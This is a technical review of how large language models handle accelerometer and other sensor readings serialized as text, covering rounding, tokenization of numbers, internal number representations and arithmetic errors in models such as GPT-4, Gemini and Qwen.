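# Reliability of language models reasoning over sensor data serialized as text

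## How sensor readings become a prompt

A program can serialize sensor measurements, such as the acceleration of a wrist, the interval between two heartbeats or the temperature of a room, by writing them out as a string of characters that a large language model can read. It puts the string into a prompt (the text that the model receives as input) and adds a question, such as what the wearer was doing or whether anything looks abnormal. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require retraining the model. How reliable the answers are depends partly on what happens to the numbers before the model processes them.

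### The stream

A sensor stream is a series of measurements over time. It has one or more channels, each a single series of values, and a sampling rate, which is the number of readings per second, in hertz. Each value has a unit and a timestamp for when the device measured it.

A wristband with a three-axis accelerometer has three channels, the x, y and z axes. It measures acceleration in g, the strength of Earth's gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared). Because the sensor registers gravity as well as movement, it still reads about 1 g across the three axes together when the wrist is at rest. In *Large Scale Population Assessment of Physical Activity Using Wrist Worn Accelerometers*, Doherty, Jackson and colleagues (2017) posted such devices to volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and received 103,712 recordings. The devices sampled at 100 Hz, between −8 and +8 g, for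 seven days, and the median recording held 58.6 million readings.

Raw sensor data needs cleaning. Doherty and colleagues found stretches in which the wrist lay still and adjusted each axis until those stretches matched gravity, which cut the average error from 81.8 to 2.6 thousandths of a g. They also flagged "clipped" values, where a movement had exceeded the sensor's range, and filtered out noise above 20 Hz. The actual sampling rate varied from 94 to 104 Hz, according to *Genome-Wide Association Study of Circadian Rhythmicity in 71,500 UK Biobank Participants*, and the researchers resampled the data to 100 Hz. Somebody who drops the timestamps from a 94 Hz recording and writes "100 Hz" in the prompt will place events at the end of a minute 3.6 seconds too early, an error that can't be detected from the readings alone.

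### One reading, from device to token

A converter in the wristband turns a voltage into a whole number. A 13-bit converter has 8,192 levels, so over a range of 16 g each level is 1/512 g, or about 0.002 g. If the z channel reads 482, software divides by 512 to get 0.94140625 g. The device cannot distinguish steps as small as most of those decimals imply, so it makes sense to round to 0.941.

Some programs don't round sensor readings before putting them in the prompt. *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) gives a sample prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the value 2.222027459944977 appears seven times in a row with all fifteen decimals. The series had been normalized (rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1), which tends to produce long decimals.

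Next comes the format. Three samples from the wristband, the wrist almost still, look like this as comma-separated values (CSV):

```
t,x,y,z
0.00,-0.125,0.318,0.941
0.01,-0.131,0.322,0.938
0.02,-0.127,0.328,0.947
```

JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, attaches a name to every value:

```
[{"t":0.00,"x":-0.125,"y":0.318,"z":0.941},
 {"t":0.01,"x":-0.131,"y":0.322,"z":0.938},
 {"t":0.02,"x":-0.127,"y":0.328,"z":0.947}]
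```

And the first sample as a sentence:

```
At 0.00 seconds the acceleration was -0.125 g on the x axis,
0.318 g on the y axis and 0.941 g on the z axis.
```

All three formats contain the same measurements. The JSON and the sentence are easier to follow without a header but use far more text. Another common layout lists the readings one channel at a time. *HARGPT* (Ji, Zheng and Wu, 2024) gave GPT-4 all the x values, then the y values, then the z values. This layout separates the three values for each instant, and in a long recording they can be thousands of characters apart.

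A fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes, and gives the model an identification number for each token in place of its characters. *The first step is the hardest* (Spathis and Kawsar, 2023) found that OpenAI's tokenizer at the time cut 3.14159 into four tokens: "3", ".", "14" and "159". Each of the wristband's three-decimal values, with its comma, takes about four tokens if the tokenizer keeps three digits together and six if it separates every digit, so five is a reasonable round figure. *TOKON* (2025), a method that rescales a series until each value fits in one token, cut token counts by a factor of two to three. If each value keeps its separator, that suggests roughly the same range of four to six tokens per value before rescaling.

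The size of the example follows directly.

| Stretch of recording | Samples | Numbers (three axes) | Tokens, at five a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | 18,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | 1,080,000 | 5.4 million |
| 7 days | 60.5 million | 181 million | 907 million |

Timestamps would add another third to the token count. A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, limits how much sensor data fits in a prompt. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 85 seconds of the wristband's output, and a window of a million holds eleven minutes.

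Almost everyone shrinks the data before giving it to the model. Ji and colleagues kept one reading in ten, taking 100 Hz down to 10 Hz. In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Health Learners* (2023), Liu, McDuff and colleagues at Google merged the axes into one magnitude, averaged it over each second and gave the model five seconds at a time. This would reduce 1,500 of the wristband's numbers to five. Another approach replaces the text with the output of an encoder, a trained network that turns raw readings into vectors, which are lists of numbers the model can use in place of tokens. The encoder in *LLaSA* (2024) used 194 vectors to represent a window of motion data that took 2,175 tokens as text.

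The units stated in a prompt can also be wrong. One sample prompt from Liu and colleagues gives accelerations "in meters per second squared" that begin 0.052, 0.052, 0.052, and the correct answer is "Running". Those values are half a percent of gravity, far too small for a runner, so an earlier step presumably rescaled them without changing the unit label.

### What the model does with the string

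A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as a set of relevance scores between pairs of tokens, which determine how much each token contributes to the representation of another. Attention allows a model to relate a peak at second 3 to a peak at second 41. But 90,000 tokens form about four billion pairs, and most of them are irrelevant to any given question.

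Next-token prediction is well suited to forecasting, because the next reading in a series is just the next few tokens. It is less suited to a question such as "What is the mean of the z axis?" A model that answers by direct reading, using the digits in its prompt without running code, has to predict the digits of the mean as it would any other string of digits.

A reasoning model is trained to write intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it spread the work over many tokens. Before such models were common, users got part of this effect by asking for the steps in the prompt. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 classify wrist recordings as sleep, walking, cycling or sit-stand. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of real cases it found. GPT-4 scored 0.795 when told to analyse the data step by step and 0.465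 when told to answer directly.

Xu, Hou and Jiang (2025), in *Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for IMU-based Fine-grained Human Activity Understanding*, gave models the harder task of identifying which of 26 letters a person had traced with an accelerometer on a flat surface. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 26.5% right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 59.6%. Without examples, neither did meaningfully better than chance (3.85%). The two models differ in many ways besides their reasoning training, so the comparison only suggests that this training helps.

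With code execution, the recording stays in a file. The model writes a short program, another system runs it over all 18,000 numbers, and the model reads back one line, such as the maximum of the z axis and its time. The model can still choose the wrong calculation or misinterpret the result. GPT-4's answers in 2024 sometimes showed the lack of such tools. Ji and colleagues report that some replies described the patterns to look for in the numbers but named no activity.

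### From early trials to consumer products

The practice dates from about May 2023, when Liu and colleagues put heartbeat intervals, accelerations and daily step counts into prompts for a 24-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. In one task, the model had to tell atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from a normal rhythm using 32 comma-separated heartbeat intervals. They concluded that the untuned model could not answer such questions reliably. It improved greatly after they trained a small additional input on a few labelled examples per task.

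In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (October 2023), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues reported a better result for plain text. They rescaled each series, fixed the number of decimals, dropped the decimal points to save tokens and let GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 continue the string. They used the median of 20 continuations as the forecast. Compared with methods built for forecasting, it had the lowest or second-lowest average error on every benchmark collection they tried. When a series was too long for the context window, they had to choose between keeping more decimals and keeping more of the history.

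Health and activity recognition followed in 2024, when *Health-LLM* compared 12 models on 10 consumer health tasks using data from wearables. Ji and colleagues reported that language models could recognise activities from raw data without any training. Three months later, *LLaSA* reported F1 scores of only 0.10 to 0.36 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on a seemingly identical task. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ji and colleagues used a stronger model and four activities that are easy to tell apart, while *LLaSA* used smaller models and offered each dataset's full list of labels.

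By 2026, language models that draw on personal health data had reached the public. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a service that uses a person's own health information. It opened to adults in the United States in July on the web and iPhones, and in November it came to Android phones and the fitness data on them, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026). Google's Health Coach, which runs on its Gemini models, left its preview phase in May after feedback from more than 500,000 users, according to Google (2026). Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* lists numerical reasoning on data such as sleep records first among the technical requirements. Researchers are also trying language models for mental health assessment. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicts anxiety and depression scores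 from many days of phone and wearable data.

### Three senses of reliability

Calling an answer reliable can mean that it is correct, that it stays the same when only the form of the input changes, or that it is based on the data. A system can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

Measuring correctness requires a reference answer, such as a human observer's label or a value computed by a program, and a baseline for the score. One baseline is chance, which is 50% for two equally common activities and 25% for four. Another is a specialized model trained for that one task, whose score can depend heavily on the test conditions. When Ji and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether people were climbing or descending stairs, it scored 0.79. The best specialized model scored 0.98 on people whose data it had trained on and 0.70 on new people, so GPT-4 did better only in the second case.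 That comparison is fairer for a product that must work for new customers, but not for a device that can learn its owner's gait.

Consistency means giving the same answer to equivalent inputs. The minute of wristband data is equivalent whether it is written in CSV or JSON, with the z column first or last, in g or in metres per second squared. The simplest test is to repeat the question with nothing changed, and consumer products have failed it. In *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a columnist gave ChatGPT Health 6 million heartbeat measurements and repeatedly asked for a heart health grade. The grades ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave grades between C and B−, and the columnist's doctor saw a very low risk of a heart attack. OpenAI could not reproduce the swings. The case also does not isolate the effect of serialization, because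 OpenAI describes custom code that organises the data for the model.

Grounding is the degree to which the readings determine the answer, as opposed to prior expectation or other text in the prompt. A model that answered "walking" for every daytime recording would be consistent and often correct without using the accelerometer data. Swapping the walking data for sleeping data would test for this, since a grounded answer should change. High scores alone are not evidence of grounding. In *Health-LLM*, adding health knowledge to the prompt raised performance significantly, but such context may help a model interpret the readings or may let it guess without them. Fan and colleagues warn of explanations that are plausible but weakly grounded. Even a grounded answer can be wrong if the readings are misleading. The columnist's resting heart rate readings jumped with each new watch, and ChatGPT treated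 the jumps as a sign of changing health.

Han and colleagues ask that evaluations of medical systems cover grounding, consistency over time and robustness as well as accuracy. Many of the early tests measured only accuracy.

### When a failure counts as systematic

Every model makes some mistakes, so a list of mistakes does not show that the method is at fault. An error is systematic if it meets three criteria. It recurs across models, preferably from different developers and more than one generation. Some property of the input predicts it, such as the length of the recording, the number of decimals or the order of the columns, so a tester can raise or lower the error rate by changing that property. It also persists when the tester asks again or takes the majority of several answers.

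Some striking errors fail these tests. In Xu and colleagues' letter experiment, Meta's small model Llama-3-8B mistook a list of accelerations around 9.8 for test scores and averaged them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored well above chance on the same kind of data, so the fault lay with one weak model. The columnist's F fails the repetition test because the next request might return a C, although the instability itself may prove systematic. The failure on letters traced in mid-air comes closer to passing. All three models scored below 6% on these letters even with examples, so the failure occurs across developers and follows from a known change in the input, from writing on a flat surface to writing in free space. However, the recordings came from two people, and all three models date from early 2025 or before.

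A result's age matters a good deal in this field, as does whether the model could run code. GPT-4's stair-climbing score from March 2024 is poor evidence about a late-2026 model that can run a program on the file, because GPT-4 read the data directly and newer models have long since surpassed it.

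## What is lost when a reading is written as digits

When a reading is written as digits, any rounding discards part of the measurement, and no model can recover it. The tokenizer then splits the remaining digits into pieces, which preserves the number but may make it harder for a model to use. These two problems are easy to confuse because either can leave a model unable to tell similar readings apart.

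### Rounding

A program that keeps two decimals prints values in steps of 0.01, so rounding changes a reading by at most half a step, or 0.005. If readings are equally likely to fall anywhere between two printable values, the rounding error is uniformly distributed from minus half a step to plus half a step, and its standard deviation is step / √12, or about 0.29 of a step.

In an accelerometer with a range of plus or minus 2 g, a 16-bit converter divides the 4 g span into 65,536 levels, so each step is about 0.00006 g.

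| Decimals kept | Step (g) | Largest error (g) | Standard deviation (g) | Coarser than the converter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 16 times |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 164 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1,638 times |

The lowest bits of an inexpensive accelerometer mostly record noise, so less useful information is lost than a factor of 164 suggests. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 g, rounding to three decimals raises the total error only to 0.00104 g. Rounding to two decimals raises it to 0.0031 g, about three times the original noise.

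Two decimals are enough for coarse activity recognition, since walking changes a wrist sensor's readings by tenths of a g. They are mostly enough for posture too. The reading on a horizontal axis changes by 0.01 g for every 0.6 degrees of tilt. But a vertical axis reads 1.00 for any tilt up to 5.7 degrees, so dropping the other two axes to save tokens may lose more information than rounding alone.

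Rounding to two decimals erases faint signals. A vibration that moves the z axis between 0.937 and 0.943 g prints as 0.94 every time, so the text given to the model looks like data from a perfectly still device. Averaging can't recover the vibration. When movement or noise is larger than a rounding step, the rounding errors differ from sample to sample and mostly cancel, so the mean of 100 readings is off by only about 0.0003 g. On a still device, every reading rounds the same way, and the mean keeps the whole error. Calibration on still stretches would be less accurate, because rounding adds an error about as large as the 0.0026 g that remained after Doherty and colleagues calibrated their sensors.

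Position estimates lose the most accuracy. Calculating position from acceleration requires integrating twice, so a constant error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of the time. After one minute, an error of 0.005 g puts the position off by 88 metres, whereas an error of half a converter step would put it off by about half a metre.

The right number of decimals also depends on the unit. Two decimals in metres per second squared record acceleration about ten times as finely as two decimals in g, while rounding latitude to two decimals of a degree can shift a person's recorded position by 550 metres. A program that applies one format to every column will waste tokens on some channels and lose needed detail in others.

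### How tokenizers split a number

Recent tokenizers mostly either make each digit a token or have a token for every number up to 999 and cut longer strings of digits into groups of three, starting from the left. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) lists Llama 3 and OLMo 2 among the models with multi-digit tokens, and Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 among those that split every digit. OpenAI's recent open-weight models use tokens of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026).

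| Reading | Groups of up to three digits | Single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1875 | `0` `.` `187` `5` | `0` `.` `1` `8` `7` `5` |
| 0.188 | `0` `.` `188` | `0` `.` `1` `8` `8` |
| 0.19 | `0` `.` `19` | `0` `.` `1` `9` |
| 0.5 | `0` `.` `5` | `0` `.` `5` |

The top three readings lie within 0.0025 of one another, but when digits are grouped in threes, they share no token after the decimal point. The token "5" appears in both 0.1875 and 0.5, but it stands for five ten-thousandths in the first and five tenths in the second. The token IDs for "187" and "188" don't indicate that the numbers are consecutive, so a model has to learn that from its training text. Making each digit its own token makes nearby values look more alike, except in cases such as 0.1999 and 0.2000, but it uses more tokens.

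Older tokenizers split numbers less regularly because they used byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that most often occur together in a body of text. A common number therefore gets its own token, but the number after it may not. Spathis and Kawsar found that OpenAI's tokenizer kept 480 whole but split 481 and 482 in two. Gruver and colleagues give the example of 42235630, which GPT-3's tokenizer split into "422", "35" and "630".

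Spathis and Kawsar also passed 200 rows of accelerometer data through the tokenizer. Their conclusion that such input could not support any meaningful inference was too strong, since GPT-4, whose tokenizer also split decimals, later scored well above chance on wrist recordings in the test by Ji and colleagues.

It isn't clear how much harm comes from splitting numbers in the input, as opposed to the answer. This matters for sensor prompts, which are nearly all input and often call for a one-word answer. Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer models to add three-digit numbers, choosing the tokens for the question and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, however the question was split. But the input may also matter somewhat, because the best models with whole-number tokens on only one side reached about 99%, whichever side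 that was, while the model with whole-number tokens on both sides reached only 85%.

The same researchers surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how their models split numbers, and 69% did not mention that the models they compared split numbers differently. In those papers, a gap between two models could come from the tokenizer or from many other causes.

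### Comparing, converting and copying

The best-known failure with decimals is the answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes this error to the tokenizer, which leaves "11" and "9" as the pieces after the point, and 11 is larger than 9. The survey does not test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that training text contains many software versions and section numbers, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Either way, the problem should shrink when every reading has the same number of decimals, because a model that compares the parts after the point as whole numbers will still put 9.11 below 9.90.

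Language models now have little trouble with short numbers in the same format. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. When the questions mixed ordinary and scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", the accuracy of seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fell to between 50% and 70% (guessing would score 50%). GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without reasoning training, scored 94%. All the models were given a single example and answered directly.

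Sensor logs can mix decimal and scientific notation by accident. Python prints 0.0001 unchanged but prints 0.00006 as 6e-05, so a channel with readings near zero may switch between the two. The test by Yuchi and colleagues included no negative exponents, so its error rates may not apply to values this small.

Units cause a similar problem. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They measured how close each comparison was with

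```
margin = log r1 − log r2 + log s1 − log s2
```

where r is the number and s the size of its unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m the margin is −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. Accuracy was high for large margins and dropped sharply near zero.

When two metric lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true margin explained 2% of the variation in which one Qwen3-4B preferred. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The model seems to weigh the number and the unit separately instead of converting both lengths to a common scale. The drop near zero appeared across the models tested, from two developers, and it follows from a property of the input. Both are marks of a systematic failure, though none of the models was a frontier model. A log that mixes 980 thousandths of a g with 9.7 metres per second squared (the larger value) can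 cause this error, and converting everything to one unit beforehand removes it.

There is less evidence on signs. In the accelerometer rows, the tokenizer merged each minus sign with the comma before it, though the merged token still contains the minus sign. Spathis and Kawsar argued that the merge loses the direction of the reading, but they did not test whether a model misreads the merged token. Ni reported that models often drop the minus sign when they subtract a larger number from a smaller one. That error is in the answer, so it doesn't show that models misread negative inputs.

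Results are much worse for exact copying. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models to write Python code containing every number in a list of decimals. With 100 numbers, 41% of the 2,200 runs were perfect, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes. With 300 numbers, no run was perfect, and 45% of the outputs contained none of the numbers. With 500 numbers, the best run contained 271 of them.

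Those numbers had 28 digits each, far more than a sensor reading, so 300 of them contain as many digits as 2,100 readings such as 0.941, or seven seconds of data from the three-axis wristband. Haque and colleagues also could not rule out that a limit on output length cut some answers short, so part of the failure may be an artefact of the set-up. Even without such a limit, a small error rate makes long copies unreliable. If a model copies each value correctly with probability q, it copies N values without error with probability q^N. At q = 0.999, that is 74% for 300 values and practically zero for the 18,000 values in a minute of wristband data. A model that writes code should therefore have the program open the data file instead of retyping the readings itself.

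Ni's own tests covered commercial models of late 2025 and early 2026, called through an interface, and Ni doesn't mention code execution. On questions about lists of numbers, GPT-5.4 got 98%, Gemini 3 got 66% to 69% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34%. When comparing decimals, Claude stayed above 90% on much longer numbers than the other two did. Ni attributes such differences to the tokenizers, but the models differ in nearly everything else as well. Some of the scores look suspicious. Gemini 3 on its lowest thinking setting got 26% on reworded grade-school problems, although Ni notes that frontier models exceed 95% on the originals. Answer formatting may explain part of that gap. A firmer finding is that every model did better at reading numbers (comparing, converting and rounding them) than at operating on them, by 19 percentage points on average and by 27 on longer numbers.

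### Whether models recover the value

A model that receives "187" and "5" might still work out internally that the reading is 0.1875. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a value from the model's internal vectors.

Language models represent numbers more accurately than the tokenization would suggest. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered values almost perfectly from the vectors that open models look up for number tokens. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that models from three families encode numbers as combinations of waves with different periods, a little like the hands of a clock. Their probes were more than 90% accurate in most tests, which used arithmetic and ordinary sentences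 about dates, medicine and cooking.

They also tested numbers that span several tokens. In a small Llama model, the second-to-last token could be recovered from the vector at the last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A reading such as 0.1875 has only two groups of digits after the point, so those digits should be recoverable, although the test used whole numbers.

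*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a probe on the last token could recover a number's remainder after division by 10 or 100 almost perfectly, even when the number spanned two or three tokens. The probe did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7. The remainder after division by 100 is just the last two digits, whereas the remainder after division by 7 depends on all the digits. This suggests that the models store the digits in a readily available form, but not everything that follows from the number's value.

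Other experiments show that a number's written form affects how models represent it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the internal vectors of neighbouring whole numbers in six models. The distances jumped between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, but not at 15 or 150. Llama 3 showed the jump at 10 even though its tokenizer gives both 9 and 10 a single token, so the number of digits matters, not just the number of tokens. A heart rate that climbs from 98 to 101 crosses such a boundary, though a jump in the representation does not by itself imply a wrong answer.

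*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that when models including GPT-4o were asked how similar two numbers are, their ratings reflected both numerical closeness and how many characters would have to change to turn one number into the other. The effect is stronger in embedding models, which turn text into vectors so that search systems can find similar passages. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), only five of the models tested tracked numerical distance more closely than string similarity. A system that uses one of the others to search old recordings for "a night like this one" may return nights with similar-looking digits instead of similar values.

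Yuchi and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they probed and questioned the same models. A probe could tell which of two numbers was larger in 94% to 99% of cases, while the models' own answers were right in 50% to 70%. Training on the task raised the accuracy of the answers to 92% on average. The models had most of the information but failed to use it, so tokenization alone is a poor explanation for mistakes on short readings. A probe for the size of a single number was less exact, with a typical error of 2.3% at best. For a reading of 0.94 g, that is 0.02 g, four times the largest error from rounding to two decimals. The wave-based probes did better, so some of that error probably comes from the probe.

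### Alternative ways to write or encode numbers

Somebody using a commercial model can change only the text. Besides dropping the decimal points, Gruver and colleagues put a space between digits, so that GPT-3's tokenizer had to treat each one separately:

```
0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0  →  1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0
```

"Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters" rescaled each series so that a chosen high percentile, not the maximum, became 1. The model then saw a few values with an extra digit and could forecast beyond the range it had been given. The paper also put spaces between digits so that each digit became a separate token. This improved GPT-3's forecasts but made LLaMA-2's worse, because LLaMA-2 already split every digit and the spaces only added clutter. Advice about number formats therefore applies to a particular tokenizer. The encoding can also introduce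 rounding error, as in the paper's example, where 0.123 loses its 3.

*TOKON* goes further, with a formula that turns each reading s into a single-token number v:

```
v = round( T · (s − mean) / SD + 499.5 ), limited to 0–999
```

The mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the data, and a search on sample forecasts sets the scale T. With GPT-4o-mini, the method cut forecasting error on household electricity data by 8% to 19%, depending on the prompt. At the scale the search found, one unit of v equalled about 0.2 amperes, so most readings used only about a tenth of the available numbers. For this task, the benefit of simpler tokens outweighed some loss of resolution.

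For the 16-bit accelerometer, spreading the full 4 g range over 1,000 values would give a step of 0.004 g, which is finer than two decimals. Each reading would take one token instead of three and need no minus sign. But gravity would no longer read as 1 g, and *TOKON* acknowledges that a model may no longer be able to use its knowledge of the physical world. Rescaling makes more sense for forecasting than for questions that depend on absolute values, such as whether a temperature indicates a fever.

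Other methods change the model. xVal, proposed in 2023, represents every number with the same learned vector multiplied by the number's value:

```
embedding(x) = x · e
```

Nearby values then get nearby vectors automatically. Chetverina (2026) points out in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* that the method loses the exact digits. Ni estimates that fitting it to an existing model would take about as many resources as the original training. FoNE, described in *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026), builds a single vector from waves based on the number's digits. BitTokens, from *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), instead uses a single number token and adds to it the 64 bits a computer uses to store a decimal number.

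Dutulescu and colleagues keep the ordinary digits and put an extra token in front of them, whose vector is a learned function f(x) of the value. When the model writes a number, it does not yet know x, so it uses an estimate p computed from its own internal state. Training minimizes

```
L = L(using f(x)) + L(using p) + 0.5 · (1 − cos(p, f(x)))
```

The first two terms penalize wrong tokens, and the third pulls the estimate towards the true vector. On number tasks with up to seven digits, the share of exactly right answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4%. The gain is modest and comes from small GPT-2-type models trained from scratch only on such tasks.

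The same experiment included NumeroLogic, which writes the number of digits before each number so that the first digit's place value is available as soon as the model reads it. NumeroLogic scored 63.3% overall, below the plain model, but was the best method for one-digit numbers (84% against 72%) and two-digit numbers (78% against 66%).

Chetverina proposes marking every group of three digits with its size, so 100400 becomes "100k 400" and 0.1875 becomes "0. 187p 500pp", where p stands for thousandths and pp for millionths. Padding with zeros turns 0.19 and 0.9 into 190p and 900p, which makes their order obvious, but it also erases the difference between 0.1 and 0.10, which shows how precise a measurement was. The proposal includes no experiments. A simpler method, placing commas after every three digits counted from the right, improved whole-number arithmetic by up to 20% in earlier work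 that Chetverina cites. That method is a poor fit for CSV files, where commas already separate readings.

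## Errors in arithmetic on readings

Finding a mean heart rate, or counting the seconds a wrist's acceleration exceeded 1.5 g, takes arithmetic. Most tests of how well models do arithmetic by direct reading use two long whole numbers, because this makes the difficulty easy to control. Sensor recordings contain thousands of short numbers, so the results of these tests only partly apply to them.

### Adding two long numbers

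In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked six models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B. All six became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The grading was lenient, since a response passed if any run of digits in it matched the true sum.

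Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. One is misalignment, in which the model adds as if one number were shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left makes it 5,555,550 and the sum 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues classed an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places, because such a match would almost never happen by chance.

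A close carry error is a mistake about whether to carry when a column adds up to 9, the largest sum that doesn't carry, or 10, the smallest that does. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, so a model that wrongly carries a 1 gets 39 instead of 29. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry gets 20 instead of 30.

Carry errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made carry errors, which usually leave nearly all the digits right, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers, which makes most of the digits wrong.

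GPT-5's accuracy followed a cycle of three digits and was highest when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It reads digits in tokens of up to three, so a nine-digit number fills three tokens exactly, while a ten-digit number leaves one digit in a fourth. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 appear to group digits in the same way. Their misalignment errors followed the same cycle and typically shifted a number by exactly three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to read one digit per token, typically shifted a number by one place. Tokens of uneven length therefore seem to cause some misalignment, but the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall.

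A reading such as 0.941 has only one group of digits after the decimal point, so the cycle itself should matter little for sensors. Misalignment could still occur in a column that mixes 0.5 with 0.322, because the two readings have different numbers of decimal places. Bie and colleagues tested only whole numbers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better, usually by writing a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied its result incorrectly.

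### How models add internally

A language model writes a sum from left to right, but each digit can depend on a carry from the columns to its right. People adding on paper avoid this problem by working from right to left. Unless the model has already worked through the columns in intermediate steps, it has to account for carries from digits it hasn't written yet.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, does this. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined its internal vectors as it wrote each digit. The vectors tracked a continuous quantity that they call the carry potential:

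```
Φ = (total of next column to the right) / 10
  + (total of the column after that) / 100 + ...

carry = Φ rounded down to a whole number
```

The three z readings from the wristband, in thousandths of a g, are 941, 938 and 947. To write the hundreds digit of their sum, a model needs the carry from the tens and units. The tens digits add up to 11 and the units digits to 16. The potential, which is the combined value of these two columns in hundreds, is 1.1 + 0.16 = 1.26, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 27, and adding the carry makes 28, so the hundreds digit of the correct answer, 2,826, is 8.

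Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of the potential Φ contains random noise. A little noise does no harm when Φ is 1.26, but when Φ is 1.96 it can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the model would get the carry wrong about 21% of the time at 1.96 and practically never at 1.26.

This would explain the close carry errors in Google's test. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9, including any incoming carry, puts Φ between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1. This is only a plausible account of those errors, because it comes from a much smaller model than most of those Google tested. In many cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could also read the correct one from the internal vectors, and they used this to correct answers as the model produced them. Yuchi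 and colleagues found that models comparing numbers show a similar gap between what they encode and what they answer.

Each digit's computation relies on the wave-like number representations that Štefánik and colleagues found. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how models add with them by combining circles of different periods. On a circle of period 5, the sum 14 looks the same as 4, 9 or 19, but a circle of period 20 distinguishes them. Llama-3.1-8B uses a base-10 mechanism of this kind for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and 24-hour times, so its arithmetic on timestamps probably has the same faults as its ordinary addition. Only a small part of the network may perform the addition. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B,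 in which five attention heads in layers 15 and 16 transfer information that later layers turn into an answer.

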